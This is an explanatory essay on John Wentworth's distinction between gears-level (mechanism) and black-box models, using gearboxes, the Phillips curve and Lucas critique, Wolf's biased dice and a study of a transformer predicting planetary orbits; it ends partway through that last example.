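# "Gears vs Behavior": John Wentworth on mechanism models and black-box models

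## How to tell a mechanism model from a black-box model

A black-box model relates a system's inputs to its outputs without describing what lies between them. A mechanism model describes the parts inside, and someone could check that description by examining the parts. For example, a doctor who knows only that aspirin lowers a fever has a black-box model of the drug, and would have a mechanism model after learning which enzyme aspirin blocks.

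John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) describes a research programme to find which simplified descriptions suit a physical system no matter who is modelling it. Wentworth distinguished mechanism models from black-box models in *Gears vs Behavior*, a post of 19 September 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. There, Wentworth calls a mechanism model a "gears-level model" and begins with an example involving physical gears.

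### The gearbox

Wentworth imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a public contest to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. The organisers record hundreds of thousands of rotations, give the teams 70% of them to fit models to, and keep the other 30% for scoring. Hundreds of teams enter, and several of the best combine their work into a "gradient-boosted deep random neural support vector forest", a joke name made from real machine-learning methods. The combined model is extremely accurate, but it contains no gears, so nobody could use it to work out what they would see if they opened the box.

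Wentworth shows what is missing by drawing two boxes that behave identically from outside, one with three gears in a row and one with five. The tooth counts below are illustrative and do not come from the post.

| Gear | 3-gear box | 5-gear box |
|---|---|---|
| Crank gear | 20 teeth, 10 turns clockwise | 20 teeth, 10 turns clockwise |
| Next gear | 30 teeth, 6⅔ turns anticlockwise | 30 teeth, 6⅔ turns anticlockwise |
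| Next gear | none | 15 teeth, 13⅓ turns clockwise |
| Next gear | none | 25 teeth, 8 turns anticlockwise |
| Wheel gear | 40 teeth, 5 turns clockwise | 40 teeth, 5 turns clockwise |

Meshing gears pass teeth one for one. Ten turns of the crank gear push 200 teeth past the point of contact, so every gear down the line moves on by 200 teeth, whatever its size, and 200 teeth are five turns of a 40-tooth wheel gear. The same thing in fractions, for the longer train, is 20/30 × 30/15 × 15/25 × 25/40. Each intermediate count appears once on top and once underneath, so all of them cancel and 20/40 remains. As for direction, each contact between two gears reverses the rotation. Three gears have two contacts and five have four, and an even number of reversals leaves the wheel turning the same way as the crank. (All this assumes one gear per shaft. Two gears of different sizes fixed to the same shaft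 would change the ratio.)

Two mechanisms that produce the same outputs for every input under consideration are observationally equivalent. A million more rows of crank-and-wheel data would sharpen the estimate of the ratio but would not help anyone choose between three gears and five. The ratio does show that the wheel gear has twice as many teeth as the crank gear. The direction of rotation shows whether the number of gears is odd or even, as *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017) points out about a similar box, and it rules out four gears here because they would turn the wheel the other way.

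The words "under consideration" matter because the boxes are equivalent only for the inputs that people have tried and the precision with which they measured the outputs. Real gears have some slack between their teeth, and when the crank reverses, a five-gear train must take up slack at four contacts, while a three-gear train has only two. Somebody who recorded small, quick reversals with a good enough instrument might therefore tell the boxes apart. The general problem is well known in philosophy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit W. V. O. Quine with popularising the point that models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same testable predictions.

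### The test

Wentworth's test follows from the two boxes. A model is a mechanism model if someone could refute it by looking inside the system, even when it correctly predicts all of the system's outward behaviour.

"There are three gears in the box, with these tooth counts" passes the test because opening the lid could prove it false. It passes even if the box holds five gears, since a false mechanism model is still a mechanism model. The contest winner fails because it is compatible with any contents that would turn the wheel in the observed way. Wentworth grants that even a black-box model implies that the contents can produce the observed behavior. A mechanism model has to imply something more about what is inside.

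Simplicity makes no difference either. The formula "wheel turns = ½ × crank turns" is easy to follow, but it fails for the same reason as the contest-winning forest.

A commenter on Valentine's post believed that posting on Facebook at about 8 pm drew the most replies, partly because it always had and partly because people have finished dinner by then and are online. The observed pattern alone fails Wentworth's test, because the only evidence that could count against it is outward behaviour, namely a run of 8 pm posts with few replies. The dinner explanation passes because it could be wrong even if 8 pm remained the best time to post. For example, a survey might find that most of the people replying are still at dinner. Valentine drew the same distinction in reply, saying that a correlation on its own supplies basically no gears, while the finished dinner is "a proposed Gear".

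The survey in that example is a side channel, meaning any source of evidence about a system's internals other than its ordinary inputs and outputs. For the gearbox, lifting the lid is the most informative side channel. Weighing the sealed box would give weaker evidence about the number of gears, since five steel gears generally weigh more than three of similar size.

Wentworth's companion post of November 2019, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, gives an example in which the side channel is chemical. Indigenous South Americans prepared manioc, a starchy root, by a series of laborious steps that had no apparent purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people who ate a lot of it over the years fell ill, because manioc contains cyanide and the steps leach it out. The traditional recipe was excellent black-box knowledge, but someone who had only the recipe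 could not have used a laboratory test for cyanide in a finished dish, because nothing in the recipe mentions cyanide. A chemist who knows that the steps remove cyanide can use the test to check a new cooking method before anybody eats the result.

*Gears vs Behavior* also concludes that if outward data cannot distinguish three gears from five, nobody can fully learn a mechanism model from outward data alone. A model that someone could fully learn that way is therefore not a full mechanism model. Outward data can still support partial inference, which the post illustrates with a pair of nineteenth-century dice.

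### Valentine's three tests

The metaphor was in use before Wentworth took it up. People at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, talked about how "Gears-like" a model was, and Valentine explained the idea on LessWrong in May 2017. In Valentine's example, an opaque box has one gear showing at the left and another at the right, and the question is which way the right-hand gear turns when the left-hand one turns anticlockwise. A man named Joe looks inside and says "clockwise". While the box is shut, Joe's report is decent evidence, and it becomes stronger if more people like Joe agree. Then the box is opened, and the observer sees a chain of gears that can only turn the right-hand gear anticlockwise. Either the observer has misread the gears or Joe and everyone who agreed with him are wrong, and looking closely at the gears is a better way to find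 out than counting how many people agree with Joe.

Valentine gave three tests for a property of models, which the post describes as how deterministically their variables are connected. The tests are here called refutation, contradiction and forgetting.

- Refutation: if the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can one infer from the failure?
- Contradiction: how incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one of its variables has a different value?
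- Forgetting: could someone who trusted the model but forgot the value of one variable work it out again?

The open box does well on all of them. If you cover one gear, you can work out which way it turns from its neighbours. You can't coherently imagine that gear reversing while the others carry on as before. If the right-hand gear turns the "wrong" way, there are a limited number of explanations, such as a gear sliding along a track instead of rotating.

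Refutation is the least obvious of these, and Valentine explained it to a puzzled commenter with nonsense words. Suppose someone claims that all blergs are fizzles. A blerg that is not a fizzle refutes the claim but teaches us nothing more. Suppose instead the claim is that all blergs are fizzles because all blergs eat snargles and everything that eats snargles becomes a fizzle. The same blerg refutes this claim too, but it also shows that either some blergs do not eat snargles or some snargle-eaters do not become fizzles. Both claims make the same prediction about blergs, but when it fails, only the second gives us specific assumptions to check.

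When a reader asked which of several things the word meant, Valentine said he was also unsure and had no precise definition. In a 2020 review of the 2019 post, Wentworth wrote that Valentine had named the concept and given heuristics for recognising it, but had not explained why they should all pick out the same models. Wentworth saw this as the gap to fill. He explained that such models have internal structure and that their predictions follow from it. If the parts constrain one another, the rest of the model determines any one value. This accounts for the heuristics about forgetting and contradiction, since a forgotten value can be worked out again and a different value would contradict the rest of the model. The heuristic about refutation works because a failed prediction means that one of the claims about the parts must be false.

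Read literally, the contradiction and forgetting tests let through a pure black-box model such as the halving formula. Someone who knows the formula, and knows that the crank turned ten times, can work out a forgotten wheel reading and cannot coherently suppose that it was six. Only the refutation test rules the formula out, because a wheel that turned six times would show only that the formula was wrong. Valentine ran into a version of this problem in the comments and guessed that a gears-like model needs variables that "aren't just the whole model", which is close to Wentworth's definition. For physical systems, that definition seems a safer guide than the tests.

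Mathematics is a less clear case. Valentine's other main example is a pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 because the teacher said to. The pupil and a mathematician give the same answers to every sum, but only the pupil could easily imagine a world in which the method works without carrying. Valentine's tests therefore distinguish them. Wentworth's would need some adapting, because it is hard to say what opening the box would mean for addition.

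### Whether the difference is one of degree

Valentine and Wentworth disagree about whether a model can be slightly gears-like. Valentine thinks it can, and places models on a spectrum from a "random smattering of unconnected facts" to a clear system of axioms and deductions. His model of his mother, for example, falls in between. If he learned that she disliked history, he would doubt other things he believes about her, but the model is far from good enough for him to deduce what she is feeling at the moment.

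In his 2020 review, Wentworth calls the distinction binary. A model that treats the system as one undivided block is a black box, and a single internal division makes it a mechanism model. For example, the five-gear box above can be divided at the 15-tooth middle gear. This requires checking that the two halves affect each other only through that gear. Once that is confirmed, the model covers situations that nobody has recorded. If a hammer wrecks the crank half and someone turns the middle gear by hand, eight turns of it will still give three turns of the wheel (8 × 15/40). The contest winner cannot predict this result, however many rows of data went into it.

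Wentworth classifies a model by how it is divided at the top level, so a mechanism model can have parts that are themselves black boxes. Commenters pointed out to him in 2019 that every gear is a black box, and another commenter made the same point in a December 2021 LessWrong thread, *Is "gears-level" just a synonym for "mechanistic"?* That commenter noted that a "gear" in a model could be a lump of metal obeying quantum mechanics or a data structure in a program, and that the gearbox model works either way. Wentworth agrees that the pieces at any model's lowest level are black boxes, but denies that this makes the model partly black-box. Likewise, he says that someone who averages the outputs of several mechanism models without knowing how they fit together has a black-box model.

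Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear* (November 2020) explains why a model should stop at gears rather than atoms or half-gearboxes. A small patch of metal in one gear contains a great many vibrating atoms, and describing each one's velocity takes three numbers. The vibrations of neighbouring atoms are correlated, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so the details of this patch reveal almost nothing about a patch on the far side of the gear, let alone one in the next gear. The exception is the atoms' average motion, which gives the gear's rotation speed and therefore carries information about every other patch. For predicting anything far away, that one number can replace millions. In general, a good component is a chunk of the system whose effect on distant parts can be summarised in a few numbers.

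Wentworth treats a gear as a black box that we can safely leave closed for most purposes. The right summary of a gear depends on the question, so knowing its rotation speed doesn't help predict the sound it makes when struck. Some parts of a system make bad components for nearly any purpose. His example is a preindustrial smith's iron supplier, whose metal varied so much that the smith had to know how each batch was made or accept inconsistent results.

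Wentworth and Lorell have since given the idea a mathematical form. They consider a hidden variable that can be determined from any one of several observed parts, and that makes the parts independent of one another once its value is known. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and separate chunks have nothing else in common. They prove that if two modellers make the same predictions about the parts, and each has hidden variables that fully explain how the parts are related, then a variable meeting both conditions in one model is a function of the hidden variables in the other. This limits how much observationally equivalent models can differ, but it helps little with the gearbox. If only the crank and the wheel are observed, the theorem guarantees that both the three-gear and the five-gear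 model contain the amount of rotation, but it doesn't settle how many gears there are.

The disagreement over whether the distinction is a matter of degree seems smaller than either side suggests. A model either includes some claims about a system's internals or it doesn't, and Wentworth is right that including them changes what the model can do. But models also vary in how many such claims they include and how tightly those claims constrain one another, which is what Valentine's tests measure. Wentworth's wording allows for both views. He refers to a "full" gears-level model in the 2019 post, and to adding more gears to a model that already has some in the 2020 review.

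### "Gears-level" and "mechanistic"

The person who started the 2021 thread wanted LessWrong to say "mechanistic" because outsiders would understand it. Some of the resistance was about tone, since the word reminds many people of the view that living things are mere machines. Another commenter preferred "causal", but mathematics was again a counterexample: someone who has read a proof and found it sound has something that someone relying on an expert's verdict lacks, yet neither has a causal model. One participant thought "mechanistic" might also cover a single neat equation with no moving parts, but said it could replace "gears-level" if it means the opposite of a black box. It seems that "mechanistic" can replace "gears-level" in Wentworth's sense with little loss.

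The gear metaphor implies that a mechanism model's claims must be about the particular system at hand. A commenter gave the example of someone who dismisses a perpetual-motion machine because energy is conserved. The argument is rigorous and the conclusion is correct, but it does not identify which part of the machine will fail, and it would be the same if the machine had no gears.

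## When a mechanism model is worth its cost

*Gears vs Behavior* gives four reasons to find out what is in the box, even though the forest that won the contest might be enough for someone who only wants to predict the wheel.

### What the internals add

Looking inside a system can replace a great deal of data. Someone who opens the gearbox and counts the teeth can predict the wheel's rotation without recording any turns of the crank. If the lid won't open, another source of information about the mechanism can make up for scarce records. For example, someone with only ten readings from a bad gauge could learn a lot from the manufacturer's parts list.

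The other two reasons are distribution shifts and system changes. In a distribution shift, the system receives inputs that differ from the ones a model learned from. In Wentworth's example, people turned the crank by hand in every recorded case, and then someone attaches a motor to it. A system change alters the system itself. For example, the box might have a switch on top that disconnects the gears. If nobody has ever flipped it, the records don't show what it does, but someone who can see the gears can check.

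Wentworth concedes that a black-box model can predict very well if data are plentiful and neither the inputs nor the system will change. His limiting case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable pattern that fits the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. With enough data, it predicts as well as possible without examining the system's internal workings.

Some black-box models also stay accurate after a distribution shift. A commenter on the post distinguished a model that memorises an output for each crank speed from one that learns a general rule, such as "the wheel turns at twice the crank's speed". The rule will probably hold at untried speeds as long as the box still works, but it doesn't include the speed at which teeth break or bearings seize. Suppose that in the three-gear and five-gear boxes from the previous section, a bearing seizes if its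 gear exceeds 4,000 turns a minute. In the three-gear box no gear turns faster than the crank, so the crank can safely reach 4,000. In the five-gear box the 15-tooth gear turns a third faster than the crank, so the box fails once the crank passes 3,000. The same halving rule fits both boxes, but neither limit can be worked out from it.

### The Lucas critique

Wentworth's main example comes from macroeconomics. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had risen faster when unemployment was low. The "Phillips curve" came to mean a similar relationship between unemployment and inflation. This black-box model suggests that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by printing money and accepting permanent inflation. In a 1976 paper, Robert Lucas complained that this inference had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of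 economic policy".

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had already explained in the late 1960s why the policy would fail. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, with some rate of inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, and firms hire more people. But once people see that inflation is here to stay, they build it into the next wage agreement and the extra jobs disappear. A simple version, with made-up numbers, is:

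unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that for decades prices have been flat on average and everyone expects zero inflation. The data will fit the rule "unemployment = 6 − inflation", and a black-box model will find it. Under that rule, 4% inflation would hold unemployment at 2% permanently, but once people came to expect 4%, unemployment would return to 6% with inflation still at 4%. If people later expected 6% inflation and got 4%, unemployment would be 8%.

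Lucas made this point about forecasting models in general, which predict the economy from its current state, the policy settings and some fitted parameters. A new policy rule changes the settings, which the model takes as inputs, but it can also change the parameters, because they partly reflect how people behaved when they expected the old rule to continue. In the example above, the 6 in the black-box rule is really 6 plus expected inflation, which the new policy changes.

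In the mid-1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Economists called this combination stagflation, and the historical curve ruled it out. Wentworth attributes it to central banks having begun to pursue more inflation and people having adjusted to it. He stresses that Phelps and Friedman made their prediction beforehand, using models whose "gears" were individual people with expectations. Macroeconomists then turned to "microfoundations", meaning models that derive the behaviour of the whole economy from individuals' decisions.

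### Whether the mechanism models were more stable

If Wentworth is right, models with microfoundations should hold up better than black-box models when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on American data from 1966 to 1997. Their black-box model was "backward-looking", predicting inflation and output from their own past values and interest rates. Their mechanism models were "forward-looking" and came from theories in which people plan ahead. Estrella and Fuhrer split the data at October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it ran monetary policy, and checked whether the same parameters fit both periods.

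The backward-looking model passed the stability test, since a mismatch as large as the observed one would occur about 35% of the time if its parameters had never changed. That probability was less than one in 100 trillion for the simplest forward-looking model and 0.15% for a version with more flexible error terms. After 1979, the simplest forward-looking model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of −0.90 with actual inflation, compared with 0.93 for the backward-looking model's forecasts. However, a search for breaks at unknown dates found moderate instability in the backward-looking model too.

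This is a problem for Wentworth's example, though Estrella and Fuhrer don't conclude that economists should give up on mechanism models. They point out that a model of individual decisions can fail because it misdescribes what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations. Lucas himself wrote with Thomas Sargent in 1981 that whether a particular model captures real structure is an empirical question.

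The black-box model's success is still odd, given that Lucas's logic seems sound. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) looked for an explanation by simulating economies in which the critique was true by construction. The simulated people looked ahead, and halfway through each 60-year run the central bank changed its policy rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the results and applied a standard test for a change in its parameters. Across the forward-looking economies and policy changes, the test typically found a break in only 6% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The highest figure among these was 15.8%, although it reached 45% when Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates. So the effect Lucas described can be real but too small to notice. Rudebusch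 warns that this does not justify using such models for policies outside historical experience.

The simulations also left out changes in the inflation target, which would shift the constant terms in the equations. Rudebusch calls this an obvious effect of the kind Lucas had in mind, and it is the one that matters in the Phillips curve story, where the constant 6 changes.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the usual tests were too weak. These tests assume that random errors are equally large before and after the break, but the American economy became much calmer in the 1980s. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the usual test detected a real change in the inflation equation only 9% of the time, while a corrected test detected it 45% of the time. When they applied a corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005, they found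 early-1980s breaks in the equations for output, inflation and interest rates. The usual test had missed the breaks in the output and inflation equations.

Their result restores support for Lucas's claim that black-box models break when policy changes, but it doesn't show that the mechanism models of the time broke less. Later mechanism models seem to have had the same trouble. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado found that most parameters drifted in a modern model with microfoundations.

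The backward-looking models in these tests also differed greatly from the original Phillips curve. In Estrella and Fuhrer's version, past inflation feeds into current inflation almost one for one, so trying to hold output above its normal level makes inflation climb for a very long time. This is close to what Friedman predicted. A black-box model may have done well here partly because its designers had learned from a mechanism model what to put in it.

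### Whether the history is accurate

The usual account of the Phillips curve may itself be wrong. In *Macroeconomics and the Phillips curve myth* (2014), the Oxford economist James Forder calls it false "in every particular". He says that the negative relationship between unemployment and wage growth and the argument about expectations were both commonplace in 1950s economics. He also says that policymakers did not try to choose a point on the curve and pursued very little inflationary policy.

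Goutsmedt, reviewing James Forder's *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, finds the evidence convincing. Forder dates the myth to the mid-1970s and traces it to several economists, including Friedman and Lucas. Goutsmedt mainly objects that the book does not properly explain how the myth took hold and neglects the great success of Friedman's 1968 address, which drew many opponents as well as admirers.

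If Forder is right, Phelps and Friedman deserve less credit for originality, but that hardly matters to Wentworth's argument, because the prediction still came from a mechanism model and preceded stagflation. Forder more seriously challenges Wentworth's claim that the curve broke down because central banks deliberately pursued more inflation, since he denies that they did much of this. Economists in the 1970s were trying to work out how much of the trouble came from changed expectations, changes in wage bargaining and other causes. The Lucas critique remains a good explanation of how a black-box model can fail, but stagflation is a less clear example of it than Wentworth suggests.

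### Mechanism models as investments

Wentworth doesn't think building a mechanism model is always worth the work. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* compares two ways to solve a maze. The usual way is to try a path, back out of dead ends and try again. The other is to search first for a long chain of connected walls with a single gap in it, since any route from one side of the chain to the other has to go through that gap. Finding the chain can easily take as long as solving the maze, so it wastes time for someone who needs only one route, but it saves effort on many of the routes for someone who needs fifty through the same maze.

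Wentworth's business example is a company that refinances car loans and wants more customers. It could test hundreds of combinations of adverts, images and web pages and keep whichever works best. Or it could buy anonymised data from a credit agency and study the borrowers. It might learn that people with poor credit usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit score within two years of taking a loan.

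The advert tests are cheap, and the company can use their results immediately. But they cover only the ideas somebody thought to test, and the winning advert may stop working when the company moves to a new website with a different audience. Facts about borrowers are more likely to stay useful after the move and might suggest an advert nobody had considered, but the company still has to turn them into something that brings in customers. Wentworth adds in the comments that learning to run such tests is an investment, since the method works almost anywhere, but that the result of any one test usually isn't.

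Whether a mechanism model is worth building depends on how many problems it will be used for. Suppose it takes 40 hours to build and then 1 hour per problem, while a black-box approach takes 5 hours per problem. For *n* problems, the mechanism model takes 40 + *n* hours and the black-box approach takes 5*n*. These are equal at *n* = 10, so the mechanism model takes less time overall for more than 10 problems. In general, the break-even number of problems is the time needed to build the model divided by the time it saves per problem.

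Each repeat of a problem counts as another problem toward the break-even point. If the loan company must redo its advert tests every month, it passes that point within a year. Wentworth says a start-up with six months of money left should stick to black-box methods. Over those six months, one round of tests a month would take 30 hours, while the mechanism model would take 46.

These calculations assume that the mechanism is right. Suppose instead that it is right with probability *p*, and that if it is wrong, we find out immediately, lose the 40 hours and go back to spending 5 hours per problem. The expected saving is then 4*p* hours per problem, and the break-even number of problems is 10/*p*. If the error stays hidden long enough to do damage, the expected loss from the damage is added to the 40 hours.

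| Chance the mechanism is right | Break-even if an error shows at once | Break-even if an error first costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 problems | 10 problems |
| 80% | 12.5 problems | 18.75 problems |
| 50% | 20 problems | 45 problems |

The right-hand column is more realistic for the forward-looking economic models above, because their errors were not obvious to the people who built them. It also shows why a side channel is worth using, since an early check on the mechanism that takes little effort can prevent most of the damage.

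### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Wentworth also uses an experiment in which people improved a device without learning how it worked. Researchers in Lille, France, built a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 20,736 arrangements. Participants tried to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things determine its speed. The wheel spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is above and to the right of the axle.

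The 140 participants, recruited from local universities, worked one at a time in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each participant then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast.

In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. The average score on the ten questions went from 4.60 to 4.47, effectively no change. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 3.3, so people understood the wheel somewhat, but their understanding didn't improve as the wheels got faster.

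In the other 14 chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person, and speeds rose at a similar rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, 32 received one that covered a single factor, and 18 received something irrelevant. Those with a one-factor theory did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partial mechanism model can therefore discourage people from looking elsewhere, a drawback that the break-even sum leaves out.

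François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved, so it is uncertain how often people optimise something like this without learning about it. Wentworth thinks the original participants had no reason to learn because they had only one wheel and one track to deal with. He predicts that people would be more likely to work out the physics if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels and ramps, which the Lille experiment didn't test.

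### Goldenberg's objection

In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a five-minute talk from July 2020, Matt Goldenberg argued that people on LessWrong build mechanism models too readily. Goldenberg, who posts there as mr-hire, tries to build them in only two areas: his main field, which is business, and the most important problem he is working on, which at the time was procrastination. In other areas, he thinks people can get 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort by learning a model's inputs and outputs. For game theory, that means knowing how to frame a problem so that the theory applies and what sort of solution it yields. People who later need the details can learn that part of the subject or hire someone who already knows it.

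Ben Pace replied that mechanism models become quicker to learn with practice. A firefighter would take a long time to become a physicist, but might then pick up biology quite fast. In the calculation above, if earlier learning cuts the time needed for a new model from 40 hours to 12, the model makes up that time after three problems instead of ten. Goldenberg answered that people who learn mechanisms only as they need them will still learn the widely useful ones, because they keep running into them. He granted that a few are so widely applicable that it makes sense to learn them in advance.

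Phil Hazelden raised the harder problem that someone who knows only a field's inputs and outputs may be unable to tell whether the field will help. Goldenberg thought that comparing a new model with familiar ones gives a quick sense of where it applies, and that the 80/20 rule still holds overall, but he offered no data for the rule. When Daniel Filan asked what experiment could test the view, Goldenberg suggested observing good problem solvers, but admitted that this would show only that their approach is common and effective, not that it is the best.

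Goldenberg said he was playing devil's advocate, and in the comments he described the trade-off much as Wentworth might: it depends on how likely someone is to use the model, how useful it would be and how much effort it takes to learn. He and Wentworth differ mainly in how often they expect a model to be reused. Hiring an expert still relies on a mechanism model, but the expert has already done the work of building it and can reuse it for many clients.

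## How to infer mechanism from behaviour

Often nobody can look inside a system, so the only data available are about its outward behaviour. These data can't settle whether a closed box holds three gears or five, but *Gears vs Behavior* describes two ways to use them to learn part of a mechanism. One is to check which variables stop mattering once others are known. The other is to combine the data with prior knowledge of how someone built the system.

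### Looking for memory

A flywheel is a heavy wheel that keeps turning after whatever drives it slows down. If the box contains one, the output wheel's speed depends on the crank's earlier speed as well as its current speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second the output wheel's new speed is 80% of its old speed plus 10% of the crank's current speed. If the crank turns steadily at 100 turns a minute, the output wheel settles at 50. If the crank has only just reached 100 from a standstill, the output wheel is at 10.

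One can test for a flywheel by comparing all the records in which the crank was turning at 100 and checking whether the wheel's speed varied with the crank's earlier motion. If it didn't, and the same holds at other crank speeds, the wheel's speed is conditionally independent of the crank's past given the crank's present speed. The box then probably has no flywheel, or at most a small one or one that isn't connected to the wheel.

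The check works only if the crank's speed varied. A crank that always turned at 100 would give a reading of 50 with or without the flywheel. The check also can't distinguish a box with three gears from one with five, because the output of each depends only on the crank's current speed.

Causal models extend this idea to many variables. A causal model states which variables influence which, and so implies a pattern of independence that data can contradict. For example, burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. Over all nights the two are unrelated, but among nights when the alarm rang, an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. That pattern suggests the alarm is an effect of both. Other patterns are less informative because several models imply them. If A influences B and B influences C, then A and C are independent once B is known, but the same is true if the influence runs from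 C through B to A, or from B to both.

### Wolf's dice

Wentworth's example of the second route is a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the mid-nineteenth century. The physicist E. T. Jaynes returned to Wolf's data in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979), and Wentworth reworked the analysis in 2019. The white die gave these counts:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
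|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times rolled | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 |

A fair die would land on each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53. Four faces are off by more than five standard deviations, so the die was biased. The frequencies alone are a black-box model, since they don't describe the die's shape or weight.

Jaynes used his prior knowledge to suggest two physical causes. When someone cuts a cube, it is easy to make two dimensions match but harder to get the final cut right, so one axis may differ from the other two. The opposite faces are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4, so a mismatched axis would change the frequencies of one of these pairs. The maker also digs out a pip for each point, so the 6 face loses more material than the 1 face, and the lighter side should land on top more often.

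Wentworth compared these ideas by marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the data after averaging over all values of its unknown parameters. In the model with six free face probabilities, if every set of probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, every possible tally of 20,000 rolls is equally likely. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ possible tallies, so each has a probability of about 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰. The value below for the model with only an odd 3-4 axis comes from applying Wentworth's formula to the counts.

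| Model of the white die | Free parameters | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Odd 1-6 axis | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| A separate probability for each axis | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Odd 3-4 axis | 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Six free face probabilities | 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Odd 3-4 axis, pips affect 1-6 and 2-5 | 3 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Odd 3-4 axis, pips affect 1-6 only | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

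The model with a separate probability for each axis includes the 3-4 model, in which only the 3-4 axis differs, as a special case, so its best fit must be at least as good. But its marginal likelihood is about 50 times lower. The 3-4 model predicts that the other two axes will come up equally often, and they nearly did, with 7,178 rolls for 1-6 and 7,084 for 2-5. The more flexible model spreads its probability over every possible split between those two axes, so it assigns little to the split that occurred.

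The winning model beats the model with six free probabilities by a factor of about 6,000, for the same reason. It puts most of its probability on tallies like Wolf's, in which 3 and 4 are about equal, 2 and 5 are about equal, and 1 and 6 together match 2 and 5 together. The comparison needs no added penalty for complexity, because averaging over the parameters already penalises a model for allowing outcomes that didn't occur.

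A fairer analysis would allow any of the three axes to be the odd one, to answer the objection that the analysis picked the 3-4 axis after seeing the counts. This would divide the model's marginal likelihood by three at most, leaving it about 2,000 times that of the alternative.

The details of the pip explanation are less certain. Wentworth guessed that a model in which the effect grows with the difference in pips would do even better, but a steady effect per pip would fit the data rather poorly. The 6 has five more pips than the 1 and came up 21% more often, while the 5 has three more than the 2 and came up only 5% more often. The 4 has one more than the 3 and came up slightly less often.

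### Whether the axis was longer or shorter

The roll counts suggest that the white die's 3-4 axis was longer than the other two, not shorter as *Gears vs Behavior* reports. Faces 3 and 4 made up 28.7% of the rolls instead of a third, and a die is less likely to land on either end of a long axis, because its centre of mass is higher in that position.

Experiments with uneven dice support this. *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions* (Riemer, Stoyan and Obreschkow, 2013) gives results for steel blocks that were 15 mm wide in two directions and varied in the third. The two end faces together came up 38.5% of the time when the third side was 14.5 mm, and 14.8% when it was 17.4 mm. So the 3-4 axis of Wolf's die was probably longer, and "shorter" looks like a slip. The marginal likelihoods don't change, because in the models 3 and 4 only had to share a probability of their own, which could be high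 or low.

It is harder to say how much longer that axis was. Riemer and colleagues fitted a formula in which the probability of a face landing on top is proportional to exp(−β*E*), where *E* is the die's height in that position divided by the cube root of its volume, and β depends on how people throw the die. For one wooden block, β was 2.69 for throws from a leather cup onto a wooden table and 5.58 for drops from a metre onto polished steel. For Wolf's 28.7%, the first value implies an axis about 8% longer than the others, and the second about 4%. The formula is approximate, and Wolf's throws may have matched neither setting.

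If someone found the white die, they could measure it with calipers, a side channel that doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. The 1-6 and 2-5 axes should be close in length, and the 3-4 axis should be clearly different. This would test the proposed mechanism, because others could have produced the same counts. For example, rounded edges on the 3 and 4 faces might have made the die less likely to settle on them. Wentworth's calculation compares patterns of frequencies, and only the prior knowledge about cutting and pips connects those patterns to the die's shape.

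### Orbits without gravity

Wentworth complains that statistics and machine learning concentrate on predicting future data and mostly ignore internal structure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much structure a network learns from prediction alone. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict where planets would move next, using 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. On new solar systems its R², a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999.

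Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. If the transformer had been using this law, it should have needed few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

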